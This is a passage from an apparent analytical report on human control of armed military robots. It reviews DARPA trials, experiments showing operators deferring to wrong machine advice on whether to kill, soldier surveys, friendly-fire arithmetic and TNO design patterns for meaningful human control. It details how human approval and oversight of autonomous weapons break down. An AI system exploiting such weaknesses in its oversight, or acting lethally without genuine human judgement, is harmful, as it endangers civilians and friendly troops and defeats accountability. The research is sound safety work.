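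In DARPA's October 2026 test at Fort Knox, one operator directed four robots, which was closer to the ratio envisioned for SESU, and a human had to approve any engagement. According to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the robots to look. The lead robot identified a possible target by itself, then stopped and waited for instructions. Two others moved up to cover it, and a person then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away.

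In 2020, according to Breaking Defense, AI could recognise and deal with threats on its own only in simulation. By 2026, robots were finding targets on real terrain. But the operator at Fort Knox had only one target to consider, and the robot that found it stood still during that time. The fan-out formula predicts that an operator would have trouble if three of the four robots found something at once while under enemy fire. DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to get soldiers' opinions of the system.

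### Does speed force armies to delegate?

According to the argument from speed, a robot that has to wait for approval fires later than one that does not, so an army that insists on approval will lose to an enemy that lets its robots fire freely. The army must therefore give up approval too. Mind Matters (2021), a website about artificial intelligence, compares a battle between swarms to a shoot-out between two teams of gunfighters, which the team that observes, decides and acts faster wins. The number of robots adds to the pressure to give up approval. Mind Matters quotes a Wired report on an exercise near Seattle in August 2020 with several dozen drones and ground robots, too many for any operator to watch closely.

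One Army scientist at the 2020 conference compared the robots' decisions to those of a car engine, which sets the fuel for each cylinder many times a second. The scientist did not want to take part in those decisions and thought that nobody should be allowed to. The comparison works for steering around a rock but not for shooting at a person. Engineers can define and measure the right amount of fuel, but whether a person with a rifle is a lawful target can depend on what that person has just done.

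The premise that the faster gunfighter wins is clearly true in some kinds of combat, such as when Patriot crews face a salvo of ballistic missiles and cannot check each shot. It is much weaker for armed ground robots, because nobody is inside the robot if the enemy shoots first. The Army's stated reason for putting robots in front is that they can take the first hit. A robot that waits 15 seconds for permission to fire and gets destroyed has still shown the soldiers where the enemy is. The argument for speed is stronger when infantry are advancing beside the robot and need its fire at once, or when the unit is losing robots faster than it can replace them.

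An army that accepts the need for speed can also let robots decide where to move while soldiers decide whether to fire, as DARPA did at Fort Knox. This would remove much of the delay seen in SESU if the soldiers there mostly interfered with the robots' movement, but it would help much less if most of the delay came from approving shots.

Using fewer robots per operator is the simplest way to keep human approval of each shot. If 50 of a unit's 200 soldiers operated robots and each could handle two, the unit could still fight with 100 robots. At the actual ratio of two soldiers to a robot, they could operate only 25. Lowering the number of robots per operator requires more soldiers as operators, and robots are supposed to save soldiers, although operators can at least work from cover.

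An operator could also approve an area or a type of target instead of each shot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a DARPA swarm exercise at Fort Campbell in which one operator commanded the swarm with a mouse while a commander followed events and an engineer looked after the robots. If one decision about a stretch of ground covers ten robots for an hour, approving attacks takes almost none of the operator's attention. But the operator no longer judges individual targets, which is a form of delegation. This is easier to justify when the targets are drones or empty vehicles than when they are people, who may surrender. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, makes a similar distinction in Smithsonian magazine. He would allow full autonomy for a few large-scale systems and ban it in weapons aimed at people. A commander could also delegate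 by stating the purpose and limits of a mission, though the robots would then have to interpret them.

A unit can also slow the fight down. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* argues that people who take less than a minute to think overlook contradictory information and ignore missing evidence. If each decision takes a minute, with 20 seconds between decisions, the fan-out formula gives one robot per operator. If the robots can be left alone for a minute, one operator can handle two. Commanders can create such pauses by having robots stop at a distance, keep watch from cover or attack one position at a time. Ukraine's slow robots near Dobropillya gave their operators time to think because they needed minutes to reach their targets, but an attacking enemy may not allow that time.

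These alternatives weaken the claim that armies have to delegate, but armies may do so anyway. Russell expects partial human oversight to "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". In the same article, Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, offers a precedent. The United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, but Singer says it adopted the practice itself after Pearl Harbor "because we were losing".

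An army also makes part of this decision long before any battle, when it chooses how many operators to train. A platoon with ten armed robots and one operator cannot approve each shot in a busy fight, even if its rules of engagement require it.

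## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice to kill

An army with enough operators to approve every shot still needs to know whether they would refuse a wrong one. Approval records are a poor guide because careful and careless operators can produce nearly the same record. If a robot's software is right 98 times out of 100, an operator who studies every picture will approve about 98 of its 100 proposals, and one who never looks will approve all 100.

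Researchers can test whether people correct a machine's advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. People can also make the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias.

### An adviser that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight greyscale aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence.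 A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, then chose to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time regardless of the right answer, so its opinion was worthless. Participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire would not be a safe choice.

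The first experiment used 135 people from a university sample. They changed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% when it agreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 American adults did the task online. They changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which can happen when people whose first answers are mostly right abandon most of them. In both experiments, participants reversed their decision to fire or withdraw about as often as they changed their identification.

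These drops in accuracy apply only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials, accuracy fell about half as much, by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

The robot's appearance had little effect on how often participants gave way to it. In the first experiment, some participants sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen, and the two groups showed no detectable difference. The online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had cameras but no face, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. An army therefore can't expect a plain display to stop operators from giving way. Participants' opinion of the robot's intelligence better predicted whether they followed it. The online group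 rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their answers, and those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who did not. But a robot that disagrees half the time on a question with two possible answers should arouse suspicion. Unless the robot and the participant tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement at that rate means that at least one of them is guessing. Most participants seem to have concluded that they were the ones guessing. Nobody told them after each trial who had been right, so they could not find out.

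Participants still used some judgement of their own. They were more willing to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so the robot's advice could dissuade them from killing more easily than it could persuade them to kill.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military identification and was not very stressful, and they say future studies should use soldiers or police. Participants also had to rely on memory, because nothing on the screen could show that the robot was wrong once the symbol had disappeared. The experiments therefore measure what people do when they cannot check the advice.

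### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In a larger survey, people had some means of checking the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds, respondents had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

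Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate isn't directly comparable with the far higher rates in the drone experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent. If the advice contradicted respondents about half the time, as the random design implies, and they changed their answers almost only then, they did so in roughly 46% of disagreements.

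How much people relied on the algorithm depended on what they knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer on its advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% estimate is based on few people, since only 25 respondents got full marks on the two quiz questions about AI. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was right.

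Respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers on the algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They had invited 529 cadets, and those who volunteered received a small bonus towards their course mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

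The cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the young civilians did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how much trust the adviser deserved.

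The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. They show both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But they count 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and if four ninths of those came with AI advice, there would be about 524. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Those rounds don't show aversion, so the true rate is probably much lower.

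The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but concede that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, being at West Point predicted fewer mistakes, but a person's AI background did not. The civilians had answered in 2022, three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, and may simply have tried harder. Twelve minutes of identifying aircraft under a short time limit is weak evidence of how either group would behave in combat.

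### When the gunner can see the target

An Australian experiment came closer to the job of a robot's operator. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner who sat in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and protected a patrol with a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a member of the patrol. In others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets aimed with a mouse and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

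The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. The warning probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Holbrook's robot also said it could be wrong and most people followed it anyway. A more important difference may be that the Australian cadets could still see the target when they decided.

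Cadets who ignore wrong labels may also ignore correct ones, and these cadets needed help. In the cabin clips, they did much worse when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer footage about 93% of decisions were right for the rifle but only 29% for the camera. Most cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably reduce this error.

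The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its labels also only named objects, whereas a robot that requests permission to fire has already classified a person as a target. An operator may find that classification harder to ignore than an object's name.

### Orders and advice from a teammate

Soldiers may follow a machine for reasons other than believing it. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) tested spoken orders from a human, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice. The 14 participants were five students, five trainee officers and four serving soldiers. Each went through 54 scenarios of up to 20 seconds and clicked on enemy robots or drones to shoot them. The researchers had told them that orders might be wrong and to use their own judgement.

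The students mostly ignored the orders and fired as they saw fit. The trainee officers and soldiers waited to hear each order in full. All four soldiers said they recognised when not to shoot, yet some of them fired anyway, so an operator who can identify a wrong target may still shoot at it. The paper doesn't establish whether they fired because of the order. Training also helped. In one scenario, participants were ordered to fire a heavy machine gun with friendly troops within 1,000 metres, and those with training recognised the danger of hitting their own side.

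This study was a class project with a tiny sample, and its report is inconsistent about whether the robot's orders caused the most or the least mental workload. It is more useful as a reason to test for obedience than as an estimate of how common obedience is.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on a question with no correct answer. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with four million.

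After a robot or human assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 49% of the cadets it advised, and the human persuaded 48%. The same assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Some had said they distrusted a computer's morals, and very few said they were just following the assistant.

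No group reconsidered the question without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice just because the researchers asked again. Still, the rapid reversals cast doubt on the idea that a human approver supplies the moral judgement that a machine lacks. If an operator's view of acceptable civilian deaths depends on the last recommendation they saw, whoever writes the recommendations has much of the control over the decision.

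### Why a more accurate aid makes its errors harder to catch

As software improves, operators will see fewer wrong proposals, but they will probably catch a smaller share of them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that helps doctors avoid prescribing errors, notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

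One reason is that checking takes time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* discusses models in which people look at information more often when they expect it to be more valuable and when it takes less time or effort to get. Suppose an operator needs five seconds to check a proposal. If one proposal in five is wrong, the operator finds an error for every 25 seconds of checking, on average. If one in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes more than four minutes, and an operator watching several robots has other work to do in that time.

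Operators of accurate software also get little practice at spotting its mistakes. If the software makes 20 proposals a night and one in 50 is wrong, they would see no errors on about two nights out of three. The prescribing study also cites experiments in which people accepted wrong advice even after opening information that showed it was wrong. So a log recording that an operator viewed the picture for five seconds does not prove that the operator judged it.

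In an invented example, a unit's software errs in 20 of every 100 proposals to fire. Errors this frequent keep the operator alert, and the operator stops half of them, so ten wrong shots get through. Better software errs only twice in 100 proposals, but the operator has come to trust it and stops only one error in ten, so an average of 1.8 wrong shots get through. The better software spares more people, but the operator now contributes almost nothing. If the unit then moves from open fields into a village where the better software errs 20 times in 100, and the operator's habits stay the same, 18 wrong shots get through. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this danger in medicine, where a usually reliable system that meets unfamiliar data may make confident errors that a busy doctor does not question.

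People may do worse with an aid than without one when it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, so fielding worse software would not solve the problem.

The evidence can even support removing the human, if accuracy on a fixed task is all that matters. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people compared faces with the help of an aid that was more than 90% accurate. The aid improved their performance, but they did worse than the aid would have done alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors. The correct answer in face matching is fixed, but in combat it can change during the decision, for example if a fighter surrenders after the software has correctly identified a rifle.

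According to the prescribing study, researchers have had little success in reducing automation bias by showing people the machine's failures, training them about the bias or prompting them to check. This is a reason to doubt that West Point has solved the problem through training. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the advice, or giving it only when they ask. In their own experiments, however, people committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Showing the operator the target through a second camera might help more, because it would provide evidence independent of the software.

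### What a trial under fire would add

Across these experiments, people resisted wrong advice best when they could check it for themselves:

| Task | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the symbol on an aerial photograph | 135 from a university; 423 adults online | No, the symbol had gone | They reversed 58% and 67% of the answers that the robot disputed |
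| Identify an aircraft, easier rounds | 236 cadets; 702 young civilians | Yes, against a guide | They changed from right to wrong in about 8% and 18% of rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Decide whether to shoot a person on film | 81 officer cadets | Yes, the person stayed in view | No significant effect |
| Weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' | 62 cadets | There was no correct answer | 48% changed their choice, and nearly all of them changed again on opposite advice |

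The pattern could partly reflect who took part, because the people who resisted best were military cadets. But the young civilians in the aircraft task also seem to have resisted better than the participants in the drone experiments, although the percentages do not measure quite the same thing. An operator with a sharp daylight picture of one person is in a similar position to the Australian cadets, while an operator looking at a blurred heat image of a wood, with a box drawn by software around part of it, is closer to Holbrook's participants.

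In most of these experiments, participants formed their own view before hearing the machine's, whereas an operator asked to approve an armed robot's shot usually sees the proposal first and may never form a separate view. The advice in the drone and aircraft tasks was also wrong about half the time, which should have made participants suspicious of it. For both reasons, the experiments may understate how often an operator would approve an error by software that is usually right.

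Fear could also change the results. The participants who were reluctant to change a label from "civilian" to "enemy" were in no danger. A soldier who thinks hesitation will get the platoon killed may accept the label "enemy" much faster, as the Patriot crew did when they believed a missile was heading for them. Tiredness also matters. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, although they did not use the automatic cues any differently.

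To test whether operators correct a robot's errors, an army could run a long exercise with blank ammunition in which the robot is right for weeks and then proposes a shot at a friendly soldier or someone surrendering. It could not deliberately give operators wrong targets in a real battle. If one proposal in 50 were wrong, observers would need about 5,000 proposals to see how operators respond to 100 errors. They would also have to count how often operators refuse correct proposals, since an operator who refuses everything would catch every error.

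Recordings from combat could show how operators decide when they are afraid, but researchers would have more trouble establishing whether the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues point out that errors are hard to count when a force assumes that the people it kills are combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

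## What soldiers ask for, and trials of control in mixed teams

The US Army has begun to ask soldiers what they would want from an armed robot before they trusted it beside them. For Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, researchers at the Army's armaments centre in New Jersey collected answers online and after mock battles and live-fire exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the respondents were American soldiers. There were four questionnaires:

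- 88 people answered 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons.
- 140 people rated ten statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or not.
- 22 people stated how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its output. They did this for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at successive stages of an attack.
- Ten people answered similar questions under two rules of engagement, "weapons tight" (fire only at targets identified as hostile) and "weapons free" (fire at anything not identified as friendly).

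Some respondents would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Some would let AI identify, target and engage, and others would accept the weapon only if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them.

Respondents wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout an attack, above all with an emergency stop to prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. They also wanted the weapon to display its status, its conclusions and how it reached them. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides on the same surveys, quotes one respondent's advice, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me", and lists kill switches and self-destruct devices among the requests.

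Soldiers most often asked for a weapon that was simple and reliable and did not slow the unit down. They wanted to control its lethality, but without much extra work. They preferred joysticks and visual displays, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle.

Some of these wishes conflict. Respondents expected autonomous weapons to reduce their workload, but some answers indicated that soldiers would have to stay close to the machine and be more vigilant to make sure it was working properly, which would add work. Respondents mostly wanted companies or larger units to hold the weapons and lend them to platoons when needed, so that experienced people could oversee them. A company commander could then refuse to lend a robot to a platoon that had never trained with it, but once the company lent a robot, someone in the platoon would still have to be ready to stop it.

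Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge faults in the surveys. They could collect little information about who the respondents were, and some questions were hard to read. The questionnaires also did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, so soldiers who disagreed may have been picturing different machines. Many answers were speculation about weapons the soldiers had never used.

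### What 90% accuracy means among 30 friends

In their written answers, respondents said a weapon must tell friend from enemy with at least 90% accuracy. Some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, and no chance of friendly fire. But when the researchers asked how confident the AI would have to be before a soldier acted, the answers started at 60% and averaged 70% to 80%.

The two sets of numbers may be consistent. Accuracy is how often a system is right over many cases, while confidence is a figure it reports about one case, and "acting" on that figure may only mean taking a closer look. The confidence figures also come from tiny samples. In a mixed unit, where most of the people near the robot may be on its own side, these levels of accuracy and confidence would be much less safe than they sound.

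Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot's camera shows 30 friendly soldiers and three enemies, and that its software classifies 90% of each group correctly. On average, it marks three friends and 2.7 enemies as enemies, so more than half of the people it marks are friends.

| Accuracy for each group | Friends marked as enemies | Enemies marked as enemies | Share of marks that fall on friends |
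|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 2.97 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 2.997 | 1% |

Even at 99.9% accuracy, a robot that encountered 100 such scenes would mark about three friends. The same effect made friendly aircraft a large share of the Patriot's targets in Iraq.

The confidence figure on the operator's screen can mislead in the same way. If engineers calculated it from a test with equal numbers of friends and enemies, "90% confident" means that nine in ten of those the software marked as enemies in that test were enemies. Among the 30 friends and three enemies, fewer than half of the marks would be right. A system with 75% accuracy, the middle of the range soldiers said they would act on, would on average mark 7.5 friends and 2.25 enemies, so about three in four marks would fall on friends. For three in four to fall on enemies instead, the software would need about 97%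 accuracy.

Engineers could adjust the confidence figure to allow for how many friends are nearby. But an adjusted figure of 75% would still mean that one mark in four is wrong, which is far from "no chance of friendly fire".

The result depends heavily on where the robot stands. If it is far ahead of the infantry, with 30 enemies and three friends in view, software with 90% accuracy marks on average 27 enemies and 0.3 friends, so about 1% of its marks fall on friends. Respondents to the Army's surveys suggested sending armed robots ahead to make first contact, which is safer by this arithmetic. They also suggested supporting fire, but a robot firing from behind may have its own infantry in view. A robot sent ahead has the same problem when the platoon withdraws past it.

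A unit can also accept more missed enemies in exchange for fewer marked friends. If the software recognised 99.9% of friends but only 60% of enemies, it would mark an average of 0.03 friends and 1.8 enemies in the original scene. Fewer than 2% of its marks would fall on friends, but it would miss more than one of the three enemies on average. That may be acceptable for a robot with nobody aboard, but not for soldiers whom a missed enemy is about to shoot. Radio tags on friendly soldiers could also help, although they can fail, as the Tornado's transponder did.

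No test can prove 100% accuracy. To be 95% sure that the software mistakes fewer than one friend in 1,000 for an enemy, testers would need to show it about 3,000 friends without an error. Each would have to be an independent case, so 3,000 video frames of the same soldier would not count. Real errors also tend to occur together. If mud covers a whole squad's armbands, the software may mark every soldier in the squad as an enemy.

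### Teams that people direct and teams that machines direct

The soldiers in the Army's surveys saw the robots as equipment, not as teammates or "battle buddies". In their answers, they assumed that a person gives the orders and a machine carries them out. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, calls this kind of team a centaur, after the creature that is half human and half horse. He thinks people and machines will usually fight better together than either would alone, because machines process large amounts of data and respond quickly, while people are better at other parts of fighting.

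In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke expect artificial intelligence to direct soldiers, rather than soldiers to direct machines. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. The software is the head and makes the decisions, while the soldiers are the body and do the dangerous physical work.

In such a team, planning software might send a squad an order to fire on a particular house. A soldier would aim and pull the trigger, so there would be a human in the loop in the usual sense. The emergency stop that soldiers asked for would not help, because no robot would be firing. The soldier could refuse, but would need to know why the software had selected that house and feel entitled to question the choice.

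Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss military AI in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast. Henschke argues that armies are more likely to hand over strategic decisions to AI than the decision whether to kill a particular person. Sparrow thinks AI should not make decisions as broad as whether to occupy a territory. He imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint what he is doing there and being told that a computer sent him. He expects such answers to turn the local population against the army.

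Soldiers' attitudes may slow this change for a while. Lushenko and Sparrow studied cadets' trust in military AI for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), because researchers often assume that young officers will trust it more than their seniors do. Lushenko says in a podcast that cadets can be trained to trust and support machine-directed warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This suggests that cadets are now less willing to take orders from a machine, but that their reluctance offers little lasting protection because training could overcome it.

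Serving personnel have doubts even about working alongside machines. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members questioned the merits of human-machine teams in an imagined war against a power of similar strength. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how well it was regulated. In the podcast, Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support systems they do not trust, because the military leadership presents AI as decisive.

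Henschke distinguishes trusting a machine from having good reason to trust it. A survey can measure only whether people trust it. To find out whether people keep control, researchers have to watch them work with the machines.

### Control before the mission and during it

TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry, has developed a method for designing and testing such teams. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) starts from moral decisions, which it defines as decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Humans must make all of these decisions and have enough time and information to do so, but machines may carry them out.

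It is often hard to tell whether a machine is only carrying out a human decision. A guided torpedo is a fairly clear case, because people choose its target before launch. Van Diggelen and colleagues are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship by its sound, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to attack whatever it classifies as a threat. They see these cases as points on a spectrum and say experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its instructions. A robot told to fire at "anyone with a rifle" would be close to the uncrewed vessel on that spectrum.

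People can exercise real-time control, deciding as a moral problem arises, or prior control, deciding beforehand. They know most about the situation in real time but may have only seconds to decide. Deciding beforehand gives them time to think, but they have to guess what will happen. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

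Ways of dividing work between people and robots can be described as team design patterns, which are reusable plans for who does each task and when it passes to someone else. One example is a surveillance drone that might fly over civilians. In one pattern, the drone flies by itself until its operator notices civilians and takes over. In another, the operator forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. In a third, people set rules beforehand and a person also makes the final decision on the spot.

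An army could use all three patterns for an armed robot. The first depends on the operator noticing the problem and being ready to take over. If the robot hands over a decision with two seconds left, the operator gets the blame for a failure the designers caused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

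van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, expand this into five patterns, each of which makes different demands on the people in control:

| Pattern | What the people need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: one person steers or supervises the robot | An accurate picture of the robot's surroundings and activity | The link is cut, events move too fast or there are too many robots |
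| Distributed: several people share real-time control | A complete picture between them | One of them knows something vital and does not pass it on |
| Prior: people give exact instructions before the mission | The ability to foresee every morally important situation | Something happens that they did not foresee |
| Goal-based: people set a goal and software chooses the actions | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the software pursues goals | The goal is vague or the software is hard to predict |
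| Teaming: people and machines coordinate as they go | Justified trust in the machine, and readiness to step in | It is "not yet feasible", because AI lacks the necessary teamwork |

Ukraine's robot gunners mostly work under the distributed pattern, because a drone crew, a command post and an operator each know part of the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area and attacks enemy radars, as an example of prior control. Its user has to foresee what could happen during a flight of at most two hours, in a setting that is not too unpredictable. Their example of a failure of goal-based control is the drones in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which use pictures of people's faces to hunt them down. No operator could predict how such a drone would treat a lookalike or a target in a crowd.

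On this account of prior control, whether a leader had control seems to depend partly on luck. Suppose a platoon leader tells a robot to fire at any vehicle on a certain road during the next hour. If only enemy vehicles come, the leader foresaw the situation correctly and had control. If an ambulance comes, the leader's foresight was faulty and control may have been lost, even though the leader knew exactly the same things in both cases. An army has to approve the order before it knows what will come down the road, so it would do better to ask how likely an ambulance is and whether the leader has allowed for one.

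The five patterns also don't cover the situations where armies most need help. The paper gives four reasons to move away from real-time control: speed, poor radio links, large numbers of robots and the need for silence. It also warns that the later patterns are poorly suited to unpredictable and risky tasks. An attack on a defended village under jamming is unpredictable and risky, and radio links are poor, so real-time control may be impossible and prior control may be unreliable.

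To deal with this, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest in their 2023 chapter that people work out the conditions in which the robot behaves acceptably and keep it within them. For example, armies could allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and ban them from towns. If no such conditions exist for a weapon, armies should not use it.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

TNO tried out a mixed team in virtual reality. Eight Dutch soldiers took turns walking on a treadmill through a simulated mission with a robot dog. In the scenario, an explosion had hit a block of flats in a fictional country. One team had to rescue the victims, while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five robots, with abilities the researchers expected robots to have in about eight years.

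The trial was meant to find out whether soldiers felt in control and what made that harder. It could not show whether they would stop a wrong shot, because the robots had no weapons. The Dutch defence ministry did not plan to arm them.

Several participants said that control mattered but should not increase their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. Soldiers in the American surveys also wanted control that was not burdensome. The researchers made limited communication a requirement for the next design, and suggested meeting it by giving the robots more of their instructions beforehand.

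Participants felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also could not be sure that a robot coming into view was friendly. If both sides in a war use similar robots, soldiers may therefore shoot their own, or hesitate when an enemy robot approaches.

At a workshop a week later, the soldiers said robots should only assist and people should remain responsible. They pointed out that the dog's camera was about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss victims whom a standing person would see. They expected trust in robots to grow slowly and disappear quickly. They also wanted to prepare instructions for ways a mission might depart from the plan, which is a form of prior control.

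These results were useful for improving the design, but they are weak evidence that the soldiers had control. The published account gives no reaction times and no count of the errors soldiers caught, and TNO had not yet built any particular control pattern into the team. Eight people's impressions of a simulated robot can reveal a problem, such as the robot going out of sight, but can't show that a design is safe.

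### Advice, shared decisions and autonomy in a hospital

TNO compared forms of control more directly in a medical simulation, described in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021). Seven health professionals handled a rush of patients during a pandemic and had to send each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Like an operator with several robots, the participants had to make life-and-death decisions faster than they would have liked.

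Participants first worked alone and then tried three arrangements, with 16 patients each time:

- Advice: software recommended a place for each patient and a person decided.
- Shared decisions: software handled the ordinary cases and gave the moral dilemmas to the person, such as two patients who needed the last intensive-care bed. The person could change who handled which patient.
- Autonomy: software made every decision, using values that the participant had stated in a questionnaire. The person watched but could not intervene.

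Five of the seven preferred the advice arrangement, mostly because they felt in complete control, and six liked autonomy least. Their average rating of how responsible they felt for the patients fell from 4.58 out of 5 with advice to 4.16 with shared decisions, and they felt least responsible when the software decided everything. All seven tried the arrangements in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison.

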